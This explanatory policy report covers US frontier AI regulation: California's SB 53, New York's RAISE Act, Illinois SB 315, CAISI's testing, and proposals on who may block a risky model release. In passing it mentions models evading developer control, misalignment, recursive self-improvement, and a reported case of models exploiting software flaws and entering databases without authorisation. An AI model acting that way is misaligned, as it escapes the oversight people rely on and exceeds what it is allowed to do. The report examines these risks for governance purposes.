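# Disclosure, incident reporting and outside scrutiny of frontier AI developers, and who can block a risky model

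## From publishing a safety plan to stopping a release: the decisions at issue

Frontier AI regulation is the set of laws and policies governing companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the United States at the end of 2026, it consists of a few state statutes, some voluntary testing agreements between developers and the federal government, and many proposals. Agreement is fairly broad on what developers should disclose, but there is much less on what should happen when a model looks too dangerous to release. In nearly every case so far, the developer has made that decision alone, and the central dispute is whether anyone else should be able to overrule it.

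### Frontier models, covered developers and catastrophic risk

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model near the limit of current capability. That description is too vague for a statute, so lawmakers have mostly used the amount of training computation instead. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first state law of this kind to take effect. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), an archived copy of the text, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general model that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, including later fine-tuning.

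A covered developer is a company that falls under such a rule, which can depend on the company's size as well as the computation it uses. California reserves its heavier duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic (2026), the company behind the Claude models, proposed a federal rule in its *Advanced AI Framework* with a lower computation threshold of 10^25 operations. To be covered, a company would also have to earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a company that trains powerful models before it has much to sell.

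The unit in these thresholds is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one arithmetic step. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide from a research group that tracks AI training, explains how to count them. A model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, then about four more to work out how its parameters should change. That makes six:

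training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text, each read once:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25

This model's training computation is just above Anthropic's threshold of 10^25 and well below California's 10^26, so only Anthropic's test would cover it. To cross California's threshold without adding parameters, the developer would have to train the model on about 167 trillion tokens, more than eight times as much text.

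The developer can do this arithmetic easily, but it is harder for everyone else because companies often don't publish these figures. Even the estimates Epoch AI is most confident in could be off by a factor of three either way, enough to put the model in this example on either side of the 10^25 threshold. More models also cross a fixed threshold over time. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26, and projected around 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Many of those models will be well behind the frontier by then.

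Thresholds can err in the other direction too, because a newer flagship model can take less computation to train than an older one. OpenAI's GPT-5 took less than its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won’t*. California addresses this with an annual review of the definitions. Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense.

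These rules are about catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines narrowly. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes harm from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form.

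Four risks recur across the laws and proposals, and Anthropic's framework lists them together: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development. The last includes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their own more capable successors. Unlike the other three, automated research does not injure anyone by itself, but Anthropic includes it because it could speed up or enlarge them. OpenAI puts more weight on it. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's blueprint for federal law, describes it as potentially the most consequential safety issue of the coming decade.

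This idea of safety leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs, as Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision commentary written for the Institute for Security and Technology on OpenAI's blueprint. More awkwardly, Khan notes, there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement. A rule can require a developer to assess those risks, but until such measures exist an outsider will struggle to say that the assessment is wrong.

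### What developers must disclose, and who decides on release

Most existing and proposed duties concern information. A developer publishes a safety framework, which sets out how it assesses catastrophic risks and decides what to develop and deploy. OpenAI (2026) released one in May, its Frontier Governance Framework, to show how its practices fit California's law and the European Union's code of practice. A system card, published with a new model, reports the model's tests, capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic would add a risk report at least every six months, covering the developer's models as a group. Developers also report critical safety incidents to government, and some rules would require them to let outsiders check their procedures or examine their models.

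A company can do all of this and still release a model that many experts would hold back. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it has published, so a promise not to release a model above a certain level of risk becomes a legal duty. But the company picks the level, and can change it later if it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, an essay on a powerful hacking model that Anthropic chose in April 2026 not to release widely, makes the same criticism of European law, which requires companies to reduce risk without specifying by how much. The essay adds that neither California's statute nor New York's lets a regulator halt a deployment.

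Suppose a developer has a new model that can guide a biology student through laboratory work on a pathogen, including steps that earlier models got wrong, and that its safeguards block nearly all such requests. Whether the model goes on sale then depends on four steps.

1. Somebody tests the model. Testers measure how much help it gives, how often the safeguards fail and how much effort it takes to get around them.
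2. Somebody judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. No measurement settles this. Two people with the same test results can disagree about how many failures are too many, or about how much the model's benefits to medicine should count.
3. Somebody may order a stop. This is the power to block: legal authority to prevent, delay, restrict or reverse a deployment, whatever the company wants.
4. Somebody reviews the order. A court or another body can hear the developer's objection and overturn a stop that lacks evidence or singles out one company.

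Debates often conflate testing a model, judging its risk, ordering a stop and reviewing that order, so a call for "government testing" may mean anything from a technical report to a veto. Different bodies can take each step. Under California's law, the developer arranges the tests and judges the risk. The state cannot order a stop because of that risk, so there is no order to review. OpenAI would have a federal body do much of the testing and let the developer judge the risk. Anthropic would have an outside evaluator make its own assessment of the risk, an agency act on that assessment, and a court review the agency's actions.

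The federal government has already taken the third step once without settling the others. In June 2026, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to take two models offline. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* observed that the government had shown it could stop a model, but that there was no clear answer about who should make that decision or what evidence should trigger it.

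### Audits, evaluations and models that never leave the building

Outside scrutiny comes in two forms that are easy to confuse. An audit checks whether a company has followed its own framework or the law. An evaluation tests what the model can do, how well its safeguards hold, and what risk remains.

In the pathogen example, the company's framework might require a biology test and a named officer's signature before every release. An auditor would look for the test record and the signature, but need not ask whether the test was any good. An evaluator would probe the model directly and might find that a patient user can get past the safeguards in an afternoon. A developer can therefore pass its audit with a dangerous model if its framework is weak, or fail with a harmless one if its framework is strict. Khan makes a version of this criticism of OpenAI's blueprint, where the annual audit would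 cover compliance with the company's framework but not the completeness of its public reports or its reasons for redacting them.

OpenAI also proposes evaluations, and the evaluators in Anthropic's proposal would publish a review saying whether they disagree with the developer's overall estimate of risk. Writers don't use these terms consistently, though. Some call any outside examination of a model an "audit", so it helps to check what the auditor would examine in each proposal.

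Deployment can be external, meaning the model is made available to customers or the public, or internal, meaning the developer uses it itself, for instance to write code or run research. SB 53 uses "deploy" only for external deployment, and excludes giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation. But it also requires a large developer's framework to address the catastrophic risks of using its own models internally. The developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks, by default every three months.

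A power to block release would do nothing about a model that the developer never releases. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, told Axios that such models could still be misused inside the company or leak to adversaries. Toner also doubted that the main check should come at release, because companies want to launch fast and any check before launch will be under pressure to finish quickly. Toner suggested instead assessing the most capable models inside each company on a regular schedule, perhaps quarterly. This seems right for automated AI research in particular, where the risk comes largely from how a developer uses its models internally.

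### What CAISI can and cannot do

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the federal body that appears in almost every proposal. It is a small office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Commerce Department. CAISI tests frontier models under agreements with the companies that make them. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024 and continue on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

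NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced those additions, reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. Developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. NIST describes what follows a bad result as "voluntary product improvements".

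CAISI cannot block a release, and its influence is limited in other ways. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in mid-2026 that nobody in the federal government or at the companies was legally obliged to listen to it. Its funding for the year was about $15 million. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. A letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) asked the White House to let the work continue and to allow publication where possible.

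The same letter noted that an executive order of June 2 had made the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency responsible for a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. Participation is voluntary. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that developers who take part give the government up to 30 days with a model before its first release to selected partners. The paper objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. The White House finalised the details in August but had not published them by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

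A bill to put CAISI into law could make the office's position more secure. A House committee advanced it in late June, as reported in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer expected the bill to bring stability and slightly more money, up to $20 million, for roughly the work CAISI already does.

### From voluntary commitments to four positions

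The current debate grew out of voluntary safety commitments that leading developers made to the White House in 2023. Later that year, President Biden ordered companies to report their largest training runs. California's legislature then passed SB 1047, which would have required safety evaluations and a means of shutting models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. President Trump rescinded Biden's order. In 2025 California followed with SB 53, a narrower bill focused on disclosure. Its drafters noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. New York and Illinois passed their own laws. In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published their federal proposals eight days apart, and two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, circulated a draft called the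 Great American AI Act.

There are four positions on the release decision. OpenAI thinks government should test the most capable models and recommend changes, but leave the decision to the developer. Anthropic would let an agency stop or reverse a deployment when an outside evaluator finds a significant risk of catastrophe, with the courts as a check on the agency. Others want a gatekeeper in place before release. Just Security proposes a regulator that can test a model and withhold it from the market, while the Great American AI Act draft would require each developer to have a licensed private verifier. Opponents of a government veto argue that computation is a poor measure of danger, that shutdown rules would deter developers who share their models openly, and that officials could use the veto in secret and with little public consent.

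## What California, New York and Illinois require

Three states have passed laws specifically for frontier developers, and the three laws are nearly the same. California passed the first, SB 53, in 2025. New York's legislature rewrote its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2026, adopting most of California's wording. Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, treats the three laws as one regulatory template with local additions. Only California's is in force at the end of 2026.

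The additions are easiest to see by comparing AGORA's copy of SB 53 with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | General-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
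| Developers with the full duties | More than $500 million revenue in the previous calendar year, affiliates included | Same | Same |
| Safety framework | Published, reviewed yearly; material changes published within 30 days | Same, but must describe practices "in detail" | Same as California |
| Report on a new model | Published before or at release | Same | Same, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
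| Risk from internal use | Summary to the Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months | Summary to an office in the Department of Financial Services, by default every three months | Summary to the Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, by default every three months |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who work on safety incidents; anonymous internal channel | No clause | As California, plus protection for any employee who reports a breach of the Act |
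| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; the department's office for missing filings | Attorney general; the Agency for missing filings |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for a missing filing | Same as New York |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

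### What a developer owes the public and the state

The revenue test uses the previous year's revenue, so a company that first passes $500 million in 2027 does not take on the full duties until 2028, whatever it trains in the meantime. A company below that threshold with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations must still publish a report at each release. The report only has to give the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, and the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It need not mention risk. Such a company must also report critical safety incidents and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk, but the civil penalty clauses in all three laws name only large developers. Anthropic's proposed spending test would close much of this gap.

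A large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must address ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, how the company reviews both before it deploys a model, how it protects unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. None of the three laws sets these thresholds itself. California and Illinois require the company to describe how it "approaches" these subjects, while New York requires a description "in detail" of how it "handles" them. That wording may make it easier for New York's officials to call a vague document a violation. Their office can also add reporting and publication requirements by regulation.

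When a large developer releases a model, its report must summarise the risk assessments it made, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved and what else it did to follow its framework. The developer may lawfully report that no outside evaluators were involved. The report may appear at the same time as the model, with no waiting period in which to object, so a state official may learn about the risks on the day the public gets access.

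Developers submit the summaries of risk from internal use to the state confidentially, and the summaries are exempt from public records laws. Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as they explain the redactions where they can and keep the full text for five years.

An attorney general can sue over these duties, but private citizens cannot. The penalties are small for companies of this size. Even the smallest company with the full duties takes in about $500 million a year, or $1.4 million a day, which is more than the maximum penalty for a first violation.

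### Whistleblowers

Under SB 53, an attorney general would find out that a company had broken its own framework mostly by luck. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that California has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement will depend on press reports, the attorney general's own suspicions and especially tips from employees.

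California protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection is fairly strong. Once an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can also order temporary relief during the case and award legal fees.

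SB 53's whistleblower protection covers few people. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer outside the safety team who comes across an alarming test result is probably not covered. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting a violation of SB 53, but a company can release a dangerous model without violating SB 53.

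Illinois protects whistleblowers better than California does. Its general Whistleblower Act already protects any employee who tells a government agency, in good faith, about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. SB 315 keeps California's clause for safety staff and amends the general act to protect anyone who reports a breach of the new law. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, so employees there have only the protection other laws give them.

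### The Illinois audit, clause by clause

Illinois is also the only one of the three states to require an audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the requirement a first.

The developer chooses and hires the auditor every year, and no state body approves the choice. The auditor must be demonstrably competent and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. It must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", though the Act does not specify whose.

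The clause defines an auditor's independence mainly in financial terms. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit but cannot make the payment, or its size, depend on the result. The clause does not prevent a developer from dropping an auditor after an unwelcome report or keeping a friendly one for a decade.

The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The developer can impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises or restricting copying and note-taking. The clause refers to materials and does not mention access to the model, so an auditor who wanted to run new tests would have to argue that it could not check compliance without those tests.

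The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10 of the Act. Section 10 covers the developer's duties on frameworks, reports on new models, internal-use summaries, misleading statements and the audit itself. The auditor must describe and explain any material deviation and recommend ways to improve compliance. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority, and disclose its own methods and conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs to certify the results.

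Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the Agency and the attorney general. If either asks to see the report, the Act again grants access "with redactions". The auditor, whom the developer pays, may therefore see more than the state does.

From 1 January 2027, Illinois will require a large developer to have a disclosure statement on file with the Agency. The requirements for new-model reports, internal-use summaries and incident reports also start then, as do the ban on misleading statements and the whistleblower protections, because the legislature set no later date for them. The framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028, though a company that becomes a large developer after that date has 90 days before the audit duty applies. Throughout 2027, Illinois will therefore require summaries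 of assessments made under a framework that it does not yet require. This should make little practical difference, because California already requires the same companies to have one. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first published report could come well after January 2028.

These requirements test whether a company followed its own framework, so a company with a riskier model can pass an audit that a company with a safer model fails. Suppose one developer's framework allows release if the safeguards stop at least 90% of attempts to get help with a dangerous pathogen. The safeguards stop 930 of 1,000 test attempts, the responsible officer signs, and the model goes on sale. An auditor would find the test record, the signature and an accurate public summary, and could certify compliance even though 70 attempts succeeded. A second developer promised 99% but releases its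 model after the safeguards stop 980 of 1,000 attempts. Only 20 attempts succeeded, but this developer has broken its framework and owes the state up to $1 million.

The auditor comes closest to assessing the risk itself when checking compliance with the ban on misleading statements. If the first company had called the remaining risk negligible, an auditor could say that the company's own test results contradicted it, although statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. But a company that reports its 70 failures candidly does not violate the ban. The penalty also gives developers a reason to promise less, since a framework with looser commitments is harder to violate.

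### No power to stop a release because of its risk

None of the three laws lets an official block a model's release for being too dangerous. In California, the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty, the only remedy SB 53 provides for a breach of its safety duties. The Act mentions injunctions (court orders to do or stop doing something) only to protect whistleblowers from retaliation. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries and incident reports but has no power under the Act to demand a delay or set conditions.

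In New York and Illinois, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the administrative costs. The statement describes the company, listing names, addresses, major owners and three contact people, plus anything else the office requires on the form. Neither law requires the office to weigh a model's risks before accepting the filing. The stated penalty for lacking a current statement is $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid costs.

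A company can promise in its framework not to release a model, and it is liable if it breaks that promise, but the penalty under the three acts is a fine after the event. The acts leave remedies under other laws intact, so an attorney general might ask a court to halt a release under a more general statute. The attorney general would have to improvise that case, because the frontier laws set no standard for how much risk is too much.

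### How the release standards dropped out

Earlier versions did contain such a standard. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have forbidden a developer to release a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable a catastrophe such as mass casualties. It would also have required safety testing, yearly outside audits, a dedicated state board and the ability to shut a model down promptly. The original RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, had a similar rule that would have barred releases that posed certain risks, according to Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025).

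Under both bills, the developer would have judged the risk first, without having to wait for permission, and the attorney general could have gone to court if that judgement looked unreasonable. But the court would have had a legal standard for the release itself, which none of the current laws provides.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The trade group CCIA reports in *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) that he considered the bill too broad and not properly based on risk. Part of his objection was that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people would use them. That objection explains less of the veto than it seems to, because SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations but drops its release standard.

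After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. A California State Assembly committee analysis presented SB 53 as a way to carry out those recommendations, describing it as "much narrower" than SB 1047 and very light-touch. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that lawmakers weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 1047's release bar, audits and board were "politically rejected", and that disclosure was the politically acceptable option in California.

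New York removed its standard more quietly, by amendment. MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, published while the bill awaited Governor Kathy Hochul's decision, explained that a New York governor can wait until the end of the year to act on a bill and use the time to negotiate "chapter amendments". These are changes that the legislature agrees to make to a bill it has already passed, and Hochul has used them more than any predecessor. The 2026 amendment to the RAISE Act replaced the whole article with one modeled on California's SB 53. It switched the definition of a large developer from one based on computation to California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. Like SB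 53, the new article contains no release bar.

The preambles to the California and New York acts both state that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". This is a statement of legislative intent that nobody can enforce, whereas SB 1047 would have made due care a duty.

There is a serious argument for stopping at disclosure. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues from a free-market position that a narrow law leaves room to experiment, while timely disclosures give the state the data it needs to deal with risks as they emerge. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, also favours starting with mandatory disclosure, because detailed rules could not keep pace with the technology. This argument is persuasive against fixed technical requirements, which could be out of date within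 months, but weaker against SB 1047's rule, which prescribed no technique and depended only on whether a risk was unreasonable. The trouble with that rule was that developers could not have been sure in advance what a court would call unreasonable.

### California's first year

The case for disclosure depends on the state getting useful data, and after a year it is hard to tell whether California does. Anyone can check whether a developer has published a framework, as the law requires. But the major developers were doing this voluntarily before the law passed, so their frameworks are little evidence of its effect. It is much harder for outsiders to check whether developers keep the promises they make in their frameworks.

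The first official reports under SB 53 are due in January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services must then report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general on whistleblower reports. Both must present the information in anonymised, combined form. The Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. The law does not require any of these reports to cover whether developers followed their frameworks or whether the attorney general investigated anyone, so there could still be little public information about compliance a year from now.

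The most substantial outside assessment so far is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment in November 2026. It defends SB 53 as a critical first step but says California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement. The paper notes that in the year since the law passed, hypothetical risks became documented ones, as models found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into external databases without authorisation.

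Several basic choices also remain open, including which companies the policy should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials should sort through information about incidents. How much detail California requires will matter a good deal, because a company can easily comply with a framework that commits it to little.

Singer and colleagues, writing for Carnegie, describe SB 53 as trusting companies to manage their risks and empowering government to verify what they claim. The statute does much more to trust companies than to help government verify their claims. It lets the state receive summaries, review incident reports and sue over false statements, but it gives the Office of Emergency Services no right to inspect a model, see the underlying test data or commission its own test. Americans for Responsible Innovation read the text more accurately on this point, and Singer and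 colleagues come close to conceding it when they call for a stronger evaluation system. They also show little apparent hostility to the state or to AI developers. One has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of their advisory group now works at OpenAI.

Stanford Law School's analysis, written days after the law took effect, went further and found that SB 53 aligned only partially or vaguely with a set of principles for AI. It argued that developers should have to demonstrate capabilities and verified compliance, while SB 53 requires them only to disclose their intentions. That is a little harsh, since reports on new models must include the results of risk assessments, though the company designs and runs those assessments and writes the summary itself.

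### New rules for California's auditors

In 2026 California moved to fill part of this gap with two more laws, both about the people who do the checking. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists them among the state's current laws. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a voluntary tier of auditors with government credentials, called independent verification organisations. The criteria for designating them are due by 1 May 2027. A developer that hires one gets a modest legal benefit. If someone later sues the developer over harm from its AI, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" its liability.

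AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, will require anyone who conducts AI audits to join a state registry and meet standards for independence and reporting, starting in 2029.

Neither law requires a developer to have an audit. California will therefore have rules for auditors, but no developer will have to hire one. Illinois will require audits, though it does not license the firms that carry them out. A developer that operates in both states could satisfy Illinois by hiring an organisation designated by California, if that organisation met the Illinois tests of competence and independence, but neither state requires this.

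In an executive order of 18 September 2026, Newsom told state agencies to speed up work on the two audit laws and to make recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors embedded inside developers, wider incident reporting and "kill switches". The recommendations were due on 16 November and were not public when Moses wrote about them. The bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 also covered mandatory outside checks and a means of shutting models down.

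A kill switch could mean that the developer is able to shut its model down, which SB 1047 would have required, or that the state can order the shutdown. State authority goes further and would need its own rule on what evidence justifies the order and who can overturn it.

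## The view that government should test and the developer should decide

OpenAI's blueprint for federal law, published on 2 June 2026, would make CAISI's testing compulsory for the most capable models but leave the release decision with the developer. Compulsory testing would be a large change from the current voluntary agreements, even if the government could not block a release.

### What developers would have to do

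In OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), a short announcement of the plan, the company divides it into three parts: a national framework built on the state laws, a stronger CAISI, and a wider programme to prepare the country for AI risks. The framework would require developers to:

- test their models for risks from hacking, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend) and progress towards recursive self-improvement, add safeguards, and explain why the remaining risk is under control
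- publish a safety framework and reports that cover how they make deployment decisions, with redactions for security and trade secrets
- hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance
- report critical safety incidents
- protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders
- protect employees who raise credible concerns about severe risks, safety failures or breaches of the law
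- face enforceable penalties for breaking these rules and stay liable for severe harm, without a blanket safe harbour, meaning a rule that shields a company from lawsuits if it meets certain conditions.

Most of this comes from the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which OpenAI wants Congress to adopt nationally in place of state rules on the same risks. Liability is the least developed item. According to Khan's commentary, Congress would have to settle how much care a developer owes, who may sue, and whether following the framework protects a company or only counts as evidence of care before a court could apply it. OpenAI also ties liability to the severity of the harm, whereas liability usually depends on how the defendant behaved.

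### From submission to release

In its blueprint, OpenAI proposes making testing compulsory once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity. It first asks Congress to make CAISI permanent, have its director report to the Commerce Secretary or another cabinet-level official, and give it staff, classified computers and data from the national security agencies. OpenAI gives no date for compulsory testing and no criteria for deciding when CAISI is ready.

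In the earlier example of a model that can help with work on a pathogen, the developer submits the model to CAISI, and a statutory deadline starts to run. CAISI measures what the model can do, how well the safeguards hold, and how risky the whole system would be in the form customers would use. If its testers find a way past the safeguards, they can recommend a fix, such as stricter filters on questions about that pathogen. The developer can adopt the fix, try something else or release the model unchanged. Whatever it does, it must publish CAISI's findings and its own response.

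OpenAI says CAISI's role is "not to approve or block deployments". If CAISI misses the deadline because it is short of staff, hardware or time, the developer may release the model without penalty. Later versions would need a new evaluation only if they crossed a set threshold, so companies could keep shipping small updates.

For models that stay inside the company, OpenAI proposes periodic assessments by outside organisations that CAISI certifies, covering internal use, security, monitoring and progress towards recursive self-improvement. These would partly provide the regular inspections that Helen Toner suggested. The assessors would send their findings to CAISI, which could use them to advise policymakers and other agencies but could not order the company to change anything.

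Government would have more leverage as a customer. OpenAI wants federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation. Khan considers this one of the plan's more enforceable ideas, because government controls its own purchasing. But as worded, the ban would cover only models that had not been evaluated, so an agency could still buy one that CAISI had evaluated and warned against.

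### The case for leaving the decision with the developer

OpenAI concedes that nobody can yet measure recursive self-improvement reliably. An agency with a veto would therefore have to base its decisions on immature tests, and its mistakes would bind every company. OpenAI prefers several sources of expertise to "a single institutional gatekeeper", and would let developers share models with independent researchers before or during CAISI's review. Khan criticizes the release procedure but accepts that avoiding a single government censor is a legitimate aim.

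The choice of CAISI, a civilian agency, also matters. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, argued that the way to keep testing from turning into licensing is to have a civilian agency do it mostly in the open. He worried that the classified process in the June executive order could become a permit system in practice.

OpenAI's second argument is that trusted defenders need the best models quickly enough to stay ahead of attackers, as its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. If a model can find flaws in hospital software, delaying its release stops the hospital from using it to fix them, while attackers may get a similar model elsewhere. This is a good argument for giving defenders early access, but a weaker one for letting the developer decide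 on general release, because a developer can give a model to hospitals and software companies first and to the public later. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-5.6, which only partners vetted by the government could use at launch.

There is also a case for making companies give their reasons in public. The administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, so the public may never learn that a model did badly. Under the blueprint, a company that released a model against CAISI's advice would have to explain why to its customers, investors and Congress. If the model then caused harm, the victims' lawyers could show a court the published warning. Many companies would probably rather fix the problem, especially when doing so is cheap.

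### When disclosure and liability come too late

Khan's main objection is that the "mandatory" evaluation is close to advisory, because the developer must submit to the test but need not act on the result. Before release, the only pressure is on the developer's reputation, and after release the only remedy is liability. Khan thinks this works for most of what the blueprint covers but fails for catastrophes, because damages do not undo a biological attack and a published warning does not stop the developer from releasing the model.

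Liability is also weak in these cases because a company cannot pay out more than it has. A disaster that costs ten times the company's value is no worse for its shareholders than one that just bankrupts it, so the larger the possible catastrophe, the smaller the share of its cost that the developer has to consider. A developer that has published a model's weights also cannot take them back if it later realises that CAISI was right.

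How much this matters depends on how often a developer would ignore a serious warning, and that might happen rarely. But the developers most likely to ignore one are those that are falling behind competitors, short of money or convinced that the testers are wrong, and a rule that relies on the developer's own caution protects least against them.

The blogger thezvi, by contrast, expected the executive branch to step in if a test result was alarming enough, whether or not a statute authorised it, and expected the major companies to act on informal signals. This was partly why thezvi found time-limited testing without a veto hard to object to. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic later that month bears this out. But the argument is an awkward defence of the blueprint, because if government will stop a model anyway when it is alarmed enough, leaving the power out of the statute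 mainly removes the rules on what evidence officials need and how a company can appeal.

Khan also questions how independent the tests would be. CAISI would develop its methods for measuring recursive self-improvement with the developers, and use measurements they supply. Khan points out that whoever defines the benchmark defines what counts as dangerous. Developers have to be involved to some extent because so much of the expertise is inside the companies, but Khan would have CAISI publish its methods, get others to validate them and keep the final say over their content. Khan also doubts the need for a new industry of certified private assessors. There are only about five frontier developers, so government might be able to assess them itself, sooner and with fewer conflicts of interest.

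### The missed deadline

The rule that lets a developer release its model when CAISI runs out of time is meant to stop the agency from blocking a model by never finishing the evaluation, and to stop Congress from blocking one by cutting the agency's budget. The drawback, in Khan's words, is that "the regime binds least when capacity is thinnest".

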